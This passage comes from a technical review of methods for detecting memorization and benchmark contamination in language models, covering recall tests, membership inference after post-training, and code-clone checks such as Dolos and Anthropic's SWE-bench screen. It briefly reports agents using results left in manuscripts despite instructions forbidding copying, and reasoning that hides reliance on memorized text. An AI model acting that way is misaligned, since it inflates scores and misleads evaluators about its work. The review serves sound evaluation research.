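P(5 or more) = Σᵢ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ⁱ

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* results from ten.

| Chance of guessing each result | Chance of five or more correct |
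|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00006 |
| 10% | 0.0016 |
| 20% | 0.033 |
| 30% | 0.15 |

At a guess rate of 10%, five correct answers are strong evidence of recall. But if the true rate is 20%, luck would produce that result 20 times as often, so a rough estimate of the guess rate can make the test unreliable. Testing more papers also makes a lucky result more likely. With 20 papers and a guess rate of 10%, the chance that at least one would reach five correct answers by luck is about 3%.

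Results from the same paper are rarely independent. A model that correctly guesses the accuracy on one dataset may also work out the accuracy on a similar one. If the ten results formed five pairs that were always right or wrong together, the chance of getting five or more correct would rise from 0.0016 to 0.0086. It is therefore better to draw the questions from different parts of the paper.

The guess rate can be estimated by testing experts who haven't read the paper, or a model that finished training before the paper was published. Both may underestimate it, because a current model was trained on far more papers than an expert has read, and an older model is usually worse at reasoning. A useful third estimate comes from asking the tested model similar questions about papers published after its training cutoff, although answers about newer topics may be harder to guess.

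### Requiring a guess or accepting "unknown"

A test that lets a model decline to answer could miss weak memories, but requiring an answer means the model will sometimes be right by luck. One study of replication let the model decline, and another required an answer.

Ye and colleagues tested seven models on ReplicationBench without tools for running code and required them to guess. Averaged over ten samples per paper, each model answered fewer than 9% of the tasks correctly. The researchers believe leakage is not a concern in their setup but caution that this rate is not a strict upper bound on memorization. One reason is that a task counts as correct only if every number in it is within the tolerance, so a model that remembers two of three numbers gets no credit. The test also doesn't measure whether models remember methods. However, the study doesn't report how often a model would guess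 correctly without remembering the paper, so some of the correct answers may not come from memory.

The same study also tested whether agents use results they are given. When the researchers left the results in the manuscripts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46% and o3's from 16% to 24%, even though the instructions forbade copying. The scores of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not rise. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that a remembered result could inflate some agents' scores but not others'.

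*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) used agents to reanalyse the data from 180 published studies and try to recover each study's effect size, measured as Cohen's d (for two groups, the difference between their averages in standard deviations). In a separate memorization test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 only a paper's reference and the claim in question. They asked whether it knew the paper and, if so, for the main test statistic and sample size. They allowed "unknown" as an answer and told the model not to guess. They would flag a study as potentially contaminated if the recalled effect size was within 0.05 of the published one. The model reported knowing 14 of the papers, but none of its effect sizes was within even 0.20 of the published one.

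A sensible guess would pass this test fairly often. If published effects were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a guess of 0.5 would be within 0.05 of the right answer for 10% of studies and within 0.20 for 40%. The test would then flag about 18 of the 180 studies for a model that always guessed 0.5. A single match is therefore weak evidence of memorization, and an evaluator would need to test several numbers from each paper.

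The lack of any match is odd for the same reason. Under that assumption, five or six of 14 guesses of 0.5 should have come within 0.20, and the chance of no match is about 0.0008. The model may have answered "unknown" for most of the statistics, even for papers it said it knew. Holtdirk and colleagues don't report how many numbers it gave, so the result is weaker evidence against memorization than "none of 14" suggests.

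They also point out that exposure could help a model write suitable analysis code even if it can't recall the effect size. The agents recovered the effect size within 0.05 in 24% of studies when they had the full paper and in 22% when they had only the abstract. The difference could be this small because the model remembered the methods or because it made little use of the methods section.

An evaluator can combine the two designs by first accepting "unknown" and then asking for a best guess on every question the model answered that way. If the model's first-round answers are right much more often than its later guesses, that suggests recall. The evaluator should still check that the questions answered in the first round weren't easier to guess.

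### Recall or deduction

A model can also work out an answer from other things it knows. Anthropic ran into this problem with BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model answered 86.9% of the questions correctly with search and other tools. Some answers had leaked online and had probably entered the training data, so Anthropic ran the model again without tools or extended thinking, and it answered 24.0% correctly.

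Some of the model's responses were over 5,000 tokens long, and in these it used deduction, working through the possibilities one by one. Among responses of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization.

Response length is a crude way to separate recall from deduction. A response of 5,000 tokens leaves room for deduction, and a model may write a long justification for an answer it already remembers. The 15.1% may also include lucky guesses and facts that the model learned from ordinary web pages rather than from leaked answers. An evaluator of replication tasks could instead ask for the number alone, then repeat the question with reasoning allowed. In the no-computation test by Ye and colleagues, allowing the models to think changed the share of correct answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Deduction therefore probably contributed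 little, which makes sense for results that depend on analysing a large dataset.

### Direct tests on papers and Kaggle solutions

Few studies have directly tested what models recall from machine learning papers. A screening step in *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) comes close. The study examined whether models could come up with the ideas in future papers, and it screened for memorization with a title-based test before choosing its papers.

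An evaluator could give the model only a paper's title and ask for the paper's problem, method and findings. But many titles reveal the problem and part of the method, so a good summary is weak evidence of recall unless the model does much worse on papers published after its training cutoff. The test would also measure recall of only the gist of a paper, not of details such as a learning rate or a row of a results table.

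*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could recall if a conference had accepted or rejected a paper. The model recognized many of the papers, but its recall of decisions was no better than chance after adjusting for its tendency to answer "accept". It also couldn't reproduce abstracts from titles. When it predicted decisions from the papers' content, it was equally accurate on papers it recognized and papers it didn't.

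*EconCausal* (2025) reports a similar gap in economics and finance. The study gave nineteen models the context, treatment and outcome of a finding and asked them to name the source paper's title, journal and at least one author. Commercial models got all three right 22.7% of the time on average, and open models 0.6%. Models that could name a source were not consistently better at answering questions about its findings. The study also notes that a model may have memorized a finding even if it can't name the paper.

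The evidence that models recall benchmark answers is stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models reproduced complete test questions along with reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving those questions zero credit changed the models' ranking.

For Kaggle, there seems to be no published study that asks a model, without tools, what a particular winner did. The existing checks are indirect:

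- *MLE-STAR* (2025) compared an agent's solutions with 25 top forum posts from seven competitions. A language model judged every solution sufficiently novel, but its instructions were to check whether the code just copied and pasted the post. A solution that used the winner's method in new code would pass.
- *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) argues that if a model had memorized a solution, a single response should score almost as well as a full agent run with feedback. This is a reasonable test for memorized code. But an agent that remembers only the winning method still has to implement it, fix errors and tune the settings, so feedback would help it too.
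- *AgentGA* (2026) acknowledges that models may have seen full solutions or recipes for useful features, but does not attempt to decontaminate its benchmark fully.

### Memory of one solution or knowledge of what usually wins

A model trained on thousands of Kaggle posts learns that gradient-boosted trees do well on tabular data and that averaging several models usually helps. If it gives both as the winning method in a particular competition, the answer may well be right even if the model hasn't memorized anything about that competition. This general knowledge is a legitimate skill that good data scientists also have.

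*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards to study how well models predict which idea in each pair scored higher. When results are public, a correct prediction could come from memory, so *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) also includes 35 ideas from unpublished projects, whose results could not have been in a model's training data. Evaluators can use the same control by asking about unpublished experiments or competitions that ended after the training cutoff.

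Another control is to compare each answer with the winning methods of other competitions. Suppose a model describes the winning method for 20 image competitions, and 9 of its descriptions match the correct method. The evaluator compares each description with the winning methods of the other 19 competitions and finds a match 15% of the time. General knowledge would therefore produce about 3 correct matches, and the chance of 9 or more is about 0.0013 if the answers are independent. The competitions have to be similar for this to work. If half of them involved images and half involved tables, a model could beat the 15% just by knowing which methods suit which kind of data.

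Wen and colleagues' method for research ideas could provide a finer measure. The model generates multiple-choice questions about the idea and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which has access to the idea, picks the right answers. An answer with probability *p* adds −log₂ p bits, so likely answers add few bits. If the total is K bits, the model would have had a chance of at least 2⁻ᴷ of reaching the idea without help. In their illustration, three answers totaling 7.38 bits lead to the idea behind ResNet, a well-known image model, so the chance is at least 0.6%.

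On 87 papers from May to September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had a median bit count, K, of 69.9. An evaluator could measure K for a winning method in the same way and compare it with K for similar competitions held after the model's training cutoff. An unusually low K would suggest that the model remembers the method. The model could still guess a method with a high K, because 2⁻ᴷ is only a lower bound on its chance of success.

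Questions about choices that went against common practice give the most convincing evidence of memorization. If a winner left out a feature that nearly everyone else used, a model relying on general knowledge would give the wrong answer. Such questions work best for recent competitions, because a surprising trick that wins a competition often becomes standard practice a few years later.

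## How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the signals

Post-training changes the probabilities and answers that most memorization tests rely on, so it can hide or distort signs that the base model saw a document in pretraining. It can also expose the model to new papers, code or benchmark tasks, and an evaluator may want to detect this exposure too.

### How each kind of training affects a text's probability

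Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, works much like pretraining. The developer collects prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. If an answer contains a Kaggle winner's code, that code becomes more probable, so the usual scores can in principle detect it.

After instruction tuning on examples of helpful replies, a model also tends to answer a prompt instead of continuing it as a document. It may summarize a passage or decline to recite it, even though its weights still hold the wording. It may also assign a lower probability to a page of LaTeX because the page doesn't look like an assistant's reply.

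Reinforcement learning doesn't need a text to imitate. In the form used for maths and code, the model attempts a task several times and a program grades the attempts. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (r − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the task has almost no effect on the model.

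In reinforcement learning, a model can train on its own attempts at a task. If a developer used past Kaggle competitions as training tasks, with the competition score as the reward, a model could learn which methods win without training on any winner's post. Searching the training text for the post would find nothing, and the model's loss on the post might not change.

### Pretraining exposure after post-training

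Post-training doesn't reliably erase what a model learned in pretraining. The one-token test by Lau and colleagues worked about as well on four post-trained models as on their base models, though its AUC for OLMo 7B fell from 0.910 to 0.859.

Post-training can bring back score inflation that seemed to have disappeared. Kocyigit (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, compared models pretrained with and without leaked maths and coding tests. The leak inflated scores at first, but after another 25 billion tokens of pretraining the inflation could be close to zero. Instruction tuning and GRPO on clean data both made it reappear. Instruction tuning raised scores only on the leaked tests, while GRPO also raised them on related tests that had not leaked. A base model's normal score on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the finished agent's score will not be inflated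 by contamination.

According to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), instruction tuning on the training set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, could help or hurt performance on its test set, depending on how much of the test set had leaked into pretraining. Tuning made the contaminated models better at new problems but also made them forget some of the leaked ones. In small models, the forgetting outweighed the improvement, so their loss on the test set rose.

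Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that memorization during pretraining can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. Earlier researchers had reported that even random rewards improved the maths scores of Qwen2.5 models, but not of Llama models. Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models' training data had included the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

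| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain without memorization, because the truncation often removed the wording that defined the problem.

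Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model with a reward that was 1 or 0 at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably. Random rewards did not reliably improve its accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems, but correct rewards did. Wu and colleagues concluded that the random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorized answers. This comparison is less conclusive than the completion test because the new problems were long calculations, so they differed from competition maths in type as well as novelty.

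Adding a chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, sharply lowered the accuracy of the Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain that followed only restored the accuracy the models had without the template. An evaluator who tests a base model in a chat format could similarly underestimate what it has memorized.

### Detecting exposure during instruction tuning

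Fine-tuning data is usually easier to detect than pretraining data, partly because the base model can serve as a reference. The usual method subtracts the fine-tuned model's average loss from the base model's. Chen, Du and colleagues examined millions of individual tokens and found a weakness in this average (*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, 2026).

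The tokens whose predictions improved most during fine-tuning were mainly terms common throughout the dataset. A model fine-tuned on chemistry papers, for example, would get much better at predicting chemical terms in papers it had never seen. These large improvements dominate the average but provide almost no information about membership. Members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did, where the loss rose less in members.

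Their method, WBC, therefore limits the influence of any single token:

1. Calculate the loss of every token under both models.
2. Slide a short window along the text, one token at a time.
3. At each position, record a vote for membership if the fine-tuned model has the lower total loss within the window.
4. Repeat this with windows of several sizes and average the shares of votes for membership.

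The invented example below has two texts of 12 tokens each and uses a window of three tokens.

| Text | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Average reduction | Windows voting for membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.1 for every token | 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Non-member | 6.0 for one technical term in the middle, −0.1 for the rest | 0.41 | 3 of 10 |

Averaging makes the non-member look more familiar, but voting ranks the two texts correctly. Across eleven datasets, WBC averaged an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%.

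Comparing an open model with its fine-tuned version could help an evaluator check whether a developer fine-tuned it on a benchmark's papers or solutions. The comparison requires token probabilities from both models and would still miss most individual documents. A negative result is also weak evidence about pretraining, because the base model may already have memorized the paper.

Shi and colleagues break down the results of *OLMo-Detect*, their October 2026 benchmark, by training stage. The average AUC of zlib was 0.59 on pretraining data, 0.78 on mid-training data and 0.67 on post-training data. All the models they tested were instruction-tuned, so the pretraining figure includes any effect of post-training.

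The stages seem to differ mainly because they contain different kinds of text. The table gives average AUCs across four model sizes for the eight or so methods that worked best overall.

| Text | Stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | Pretraining | 0.50 |
| Python code | Pretraining | 0.59 |
| GSM8K school maths problems | Mid-training | 0.88 |
| WildChat conversations | Instruction tuning | 0.62 |
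| Pairs of better and worse replies | Preference training | 0.50 |
| GSM8K with worked reasoning | Reinforcement learning | 0.90 |
| MATH with worked reasoning | Reinforcement learning | 0.74 |

Without the three sets based on GSM8K and MATH, the stage averages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. The MATH members appeared only 1.5 times on average, while some web pages that were harder to detect appeared nine times, so repetition doesn't explain why those three sets were so easy to detect. GSM8K problems were also in the mid-training data, and the model may have learned their wording there. The high scores in the last two rows therefore don't show that reinforcement learning leaves a strong trace in a text's probability.

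### Detecting exposure during reinforcement learning

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two kinds of post-training by using the same problems for both. They chose 128 problems from MATH-500 that Qwen2-7B could sometimes solve, put 64 of them into a pool of 640 training problems and held out the other 64. They instruction-tuned one version of the model on written solutions and trained another with GRPO, using a reward that depended almost entirely on the final answer. They then scored the reference solutions.

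| Model | AUC of average loss | AUC of Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Instruction tuning, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Instruction tuning, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Reinforcement learning, same exposure as one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Reinforcement learning, same exposure as two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average loss on the members' reference solutions by 0.56 per token, but it raised the loss on non-members by the same amount, so the scores couldn't separate the two groups. The model's success rate rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. Exposure to the problems could therefore raise a benchmark score without these tests detecting it. The evidence for this benefit is limited, because the final gap in success rates of 8.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9.

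Several newer methods look for changes in behaviour instead. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Critique, a test based on the observation that reinforcement learning often narrows a model to one way of solving a problem. The test asks the model to solve a problem and then to solve it a different way. It measures the model's uncertainty at each token (the entropy of its next-token probabilities) and compares the patterns in the two answers. Similar patterns suggest that the model trained on the problem.

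Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while perplexity scored 0.51 and 0.53. Two of the four test sets were single years of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, half of which served as members. With groups that small, random guessing would give an AUC between about 0.29 and 0.71 in 95% of cases. On the two larger sets, both of logic puzzles, Self-Critique scored 0.63 to 0.67. In tests by Shi and colleagues, it averaged 0.47 on post-training data.

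An evaluator who has the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning can compare it directly with the newer model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DIBA. Both models attempt each task four to eight times, and a classifier uses the change in success rate and the change in the probabilities of the newer model's answers to predict whether the task was in the training set. On Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, DIBA's AUC was 0.71 to 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for methods based on likelihood or entropy.

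The result depended heavily on how often the model solved a problem before and after training. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the AUC was 0.88 on problems where training had changed the success rate or the model succeeded only sometimes. It was lower, as the advantage formula would suggest, on problems that neither checkpoint ever solved (0.66) and on those that both always solved (0.53). False positives were mostly easy problems on which the model had improved through general practice.

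These figures also came from favourable conditions. The classifier had labelled examples from the same set of problems, and a full training run went through the data 60 times. Applying DIBA to Kaggle tasks would also be slow, since each attempt can take an agent up to 24 hours.

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's internal state changes at each layer when key information is removed from a question, compared with the change for similar questions. On the released model LIMR, this gave an AUC of 0.80 and detected 46% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. But the 30 members came from LIMR's training set and the 30 non-members from AIME 2026, so differences between the two sources may explain some of this result.

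### Reinforcement learning after contaminated fine-tuning

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning hides earlier fine-tuning on benchmark answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of clean data and half of the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger reasoning model, and then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The detectors scored eight of the model's own answers to each question, because an outside evaluator wouldn't have the answers used in training.

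| Contaminated model | Benchmark average | AUC, average loss | AUC, Min-K% | AUC, likelihood ratio with a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 47.2% | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.891 |
| After GRPO on clean data | 45.6% | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.801 |
| After GRPO on clean and benchmark data | 45.0% | 0.588 | 0.585 | 0.749 |

A model trained only on clean data averaged 38.4% before GRPO and 40.5% after it. After clean GRPO, the contaminated model still scored about five percentage points higher, but the evidence of contamination was much weaker. In a longer run of 156 steps, detection with average loss and Min-K% fell to near chance.

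GRPO seems to hide contamination because of clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. When Wang and colleagues removed clipping from GRPO, the AUC of average loss fell by only 0.02 instead of 0.14. Their explanation is that clipping reduces the influence of unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions. Training then reinforces the model's typical answers to those questions, and its confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on seen ones. Simple forgetting doesn't explain the effect, because four more passes of instruction tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination.

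Contamination was also hard to detect when it happened in the final stage of training. Wang and colleagues took four models that already reasoned at length and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions with full written reasoning. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but average loss identified the questions used in fine-tuning with an AUC of only 0.63. The likelihood ratio had an average AUC of about 0.60 across the four models. The models became more confident on unseen questions of the same kind too, which suggests that they had learned how to solve such questions instead of memorizing particular answers, though their scores were still inflated.

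### Choosing a checkpoint and interpreting its output

To test for pretraining exposure, an evaluator should use the base model if one is available, as Chan and colleagues did for MLE-bench, and feed it the raw document without a chat template. Testing the base model can't detect exposure during later training, so the evaluator should also test the exact model that the agent uses. The report should state which checkpoint each result came from, because in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a test of the same contaminated model could look fairly informative before GRPO and nearly useless after it.

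Evaluators shouldn't apply a cutoff set on the base model to its chat version. Suppose an evaluator flags texts with an average loss below 1.0, and a memorized solution has a loss of 0.8. If reinforcement learning raised every loss by 0.56, as it did in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the solution's loss would be 1.36 and the evaluator would miss it. Fine-tuning on similar material can instead lower the loss of unseen texts and cause false positives. The evaluator therefore has to rescore the comparison texts with each checkpoint and set a new cutoff.

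Even the direction of a score may change with the kind of text. ReCaLL puts unseen text before the tested text and relies on this disrupting predictions more for members. On the GSM8K problems in the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, the added problems served as examples of the format and improved predictions for members. The AUC was 0.10, meaning that the method ranked members below non-members in about 90% of pairs.

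A reasoning model's written reasoning can provide direct evidence of memorization, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the Django parameter that made OpenAI suspicious of SWE-bench Verified. If an agent's reasoning names a paper, repository or winning team, the evaluator should check that the source exists, that it contains the detail in question, and that the agent didn't find that detail in the prompt or through a search.

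Reasoning that names no source is not evidence that the model solved the task independently. A reward for the final answer gives a model no incentive to state where an idea came from. In one example from Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B received only the opening words of a problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It reproduced the rest of the question, which was about perfect powers, solved it step by step and got the correct answer, 7. The working looks like an ordinary solution and doesn't mention that the model had supplied most of the question.

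## Comparing agent-written code with the original

A model can know a solution without using it, so the code an agent writes during a benchmark run is more direct evidence of copying than what the model recalls in a separate test. An evaluator can compare this code with the paper's repository or the winners' notebooks without access to the model.

### The four types of clone

Programmers call two similar pieces of code clones, whether or not anyone copied them. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, describe four standard types. Suppose a winner's notebook contains this invented function, which raises any prediction below 0.05 to 0.05 and then takes the average:

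```python
def clipped_mean(scores):
    total = 0
    for s in scores:
        total += max(s, 0.05)
    return total / len(scores)
```

A Type-1 clone differs only in layout and comments:

```python
def clipped_mean(scores):
    # avoid very small predictions
    total = 0
    for s in scores:
        total += max(s, 0.05)

    return total / len(scores)
```

In a Type-2 clone, names or constants may also differ:

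```python
def floor_average(preds):
    acc = 0
    for p in preds:
        acc += max(p, 0.05)
    return acc / len(preds)
```

In a Type-3 clone, someone has also added, removed or changed statements:

```python
def floor_average(preds):
    acc = 0
    for p in preds:
        if p is None:
            continue
        acc += max(p, 0.05)
    return acc / len(preds)
```

A Type-4 clone does the same job with different code:

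```python
def floor_average(preds):
    return np.clip(preds, 0.05, None).mean()
```

| Type | What differs | Tools that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments | Simian, and most other clone detectors |
| 2 | Names and constants too | Dolos, and other tools that replace every name with a placeholder |
| 3 | Some statements too | ConQAT and Deckard; Dolos, if long enough passages are unchanged |
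| 4 | Nearly all the code | Very few, such as CCCD; running both programs and comparing their output |

In *Scenario-Based Comparison of Clone Detection Techniques*, Roy and Cordy compared detection methods by imagining a series of edits to copied code and estimating which methods would still find the copy.

A tool that finds only exact copies produces the clearest matches, but many of them are uninteresting. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* reports a manual check of 381 matches of at least six lines from one such tool, Simian. Of these, 216 contained licence or copyright notices and 129 contained import statements.

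Researchers disagree about how much code can change before a Type-3 clone stops being a clone. Type-4 clones are a bigger problem for an evaluator because any two correct solutions to the same task do the same job. An agent's program may therefore give the same output as the original only because the agent solved the task.

### How Dolos measures similarity

Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, describe how their plagiarism detector compares two files:

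1. Parse each file into a syntax tree, hide the names, comments and contents of text strings, and write out the tree as a sequence of tokens. After this step, "a + b" and "x + y" are identical.
2. Take every run of k consecutive tokens, moving forward one token at a time.
3. Convert each run into a number, called a hash. Identical runs always have the same hash.
4. Slide a window over the hashes and keep the smallest one in each window. The hashes kept are the file's fingerprints.
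5. Count how many fingerprints in each file also occur in the other, add the two counts, and divide by the total number of fingerprints in both files.

*Measuring code similarity*, a blog post by a developer who used Dolos to check coding interviews, gives the default settings as k = 23 and a window of 17 hashes. In its example, one file has five fingerprints, the other has four, and they share three, so the similarity is (3 + 3)/(5 + 4), or 67%.

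The fourth step saves memory but can miss short matches. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) introduced this way of choosing fingerprints in *Winnowing* and proved that it always detects a shared passage of at least w + k − 1 tokens, where w is the window size. With its default settings, Dolos always detects a shared passage of 39 or more tokens, may miss one of 23 to 38, and never detects a shorter one.

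Renaming variables doesn't affect the score, and moving whole functions around has little effect. Changing the structure has a large effect, because one changed token alters all 23 runs that include it. The table shows how quickly the similarity falls when a copied file has single tokens changed at regular intervals. It leaves out the small effect of keeping only some of the hashes.

| One change every | Runs that still match |
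|---|---|
| 230 tokens | 90% |
| 115 tokens | 80% |
| 57 tokens | 60% |
| 46 tokens | 50% |
| 23 tokens | 0% |

Dolos counts the brackets that mark the syntax tree's structure as tokens, so even short code has many tokens. A two-line function that adds two numbers has 30. At that density, removing every match would take a structural change in nearly every line, but one change about every four lines would lower a complete copy's similarity to 60%.

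### The plagiarism check in MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues used Dolos to look for copying in MLE-bench. For each competition, they compared the agent's submitted code with the top 50 public notebooks, many of which contain successful solutions. They kept k at 23 and sent any file with a similarity above 60% to human review. The benchmark's rules allow them to disqualify an attempt for plagiarism.

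The check covered every submission that won a medal and found no plagiarism. No medal-winning submission by GPT-4o or o1-preview with AIDE, an agent program designed for Kaggle, had a similarity score above 60%.

This is good evidence that those agents did not submit lightly edited copies of popular notebooks. It is weaker evidence against partial copying, because the score depends on the lengths of both files. If an agent copies a whole notebook with 300 fingerprints into a script with 700, the similarity is (300 + 300)/(300 + 700), or exactly 60%, which is not high enough for review. The same copy would score lower in a longer script.

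The code the model memorized may also be missing from the top 50 notebooks. A winner may have published it on GitHub or in a notebook that few people noticed. An evaluator should therefore include the winners' own code in the comparison wherever it is available.

The 60% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Maertens and colleagues say that the best cutoff depends heavily on the collection, including the length of the files, the programming language and the variety of possible solutions. Dolos therefore estimates a cutoff for each collection. It plots each file's similarity to its closest match, which should produce two peaks if some files are copies. The lower peak represents independent work and the higher one represents copies, and Dolos puts the cutoff roughly where they meet. In one of their examples, the cutoff was 83%. An evaluator could do the same for each competition's notebooks instead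 of using 60% for all.

No cutoff would detect an agent that reuses a winner's strategy but not its code. Suppose the winner of an image competition trained on unusually large images, used the model's own confident predictions as extra training labels, and averaged five models. An agent that remembers this strategy could implement it with a different library, in code that shares hardly any fingerprints with the winner's. Chan and colleagues ran their familiarity test for this reason. An evaluator could also compare the main choices in the agent's solution with the winning methods of similar competitions, as in a recall test.

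### Adapting the comparison to repositories

Comparing single files can badly underestimate copying from a repository. If a repository has five files with 100 fingerprints each and an agent copies all five into one script, the script's similarity to each file is only (100 + 100)/(100 + 500), or 33%. Maertens and colleagues list support for multi-file projects as future work.

An evaluator can avoid this by pooling the fingerprints of the whole repository, then calculating what share of the agent's code appears in the repository and what share of the repository appears in the agent's code. In the example, both are close to 100%. The longest matching passage, which Dolos also reports, is useful when an agent has copied only one function. The evaluator should leave out fingerprints that are common in unrelated projects, since they are probably boilerplate.

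### Anthropic's screen of SWE-bench patches

Fingerprints are less suitable for bug fixes, which may be only a few lines long. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified questioned models about the tasks, but Anthropic examined the fixes that its models had written. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a screen of three versions of the benchmark: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. It worked as follows:

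1. A Claude model compared each patch (a set of code changes) with the reference patch and gave a probability from 0 to 1 that it was memorized. The evidence it looked for included code that was identical even though other approaches would have worked, and distinctive comments that matched the reference.
2. Its instructions were to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway, given the constraints of the problem.
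3. A separate rule flagged patches that repeated a substantial amount of the reference patch's comments word for word.
4. Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and two earlier Claude models. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, it marked the problem as potentially memorized.
5. It removed the marked problems and recalculated every model's score. It repeated this for the full range of cutoffs on the memorization probability instead of choosing only one.

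Anthropic set the reference cutoff at 0.7 to catch as many cases as possible. At that cutoff, the screen removed 8 to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The table gives the scores before any problems were removed.

| Benchmark | Problems screened | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
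| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |

Even the smallest lead would still be at least 6 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every cutoff, although the results became erratic when fewer than about 30 problems were left. It also improved on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

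This conclusion seems reasonable, but it is about the difference between models. If all of them had memorized the same fixes, every score could be inflated without much effect on the lead. Anthropic did find signs of memorization in all three benchmarks. It also reports that Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same as it added the flagged problems back, while the earlier models' pass rates fell. This suggests that the flagged problems were harder and that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of them. Another possible explanation is that only the stronger model could solve them and correct solutions to hard problems tend to resemble the reference.

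Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect and that identifying memorization afterwards is always approximate, but it doesn't report how often they flag a patch for a problem the model could not have seen. Even a low error rate would matter, because one flagged attempt is enough to remove a problem. If three models each made five attempts at every problem and the checks wrongly flagged 1% of attempts at random, the checks would remove about 14% of the problems even if no model had memorized anything. The 8 to 15% is therefore not an estimate of how much of the benchmark was memorized.

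A match with the reference also doesn't prove that the model needed its memory. In one case, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution before it seemed to remember the reference patch. Its final patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the reference. An evaluator who looked only at the patch would miss the earlier solution.

The screen may differ for newer models. Anthropic has since published system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so anyone comparing filtered scores should check which detectors and cutoffs apply to each model.

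### How similar independent solutions are

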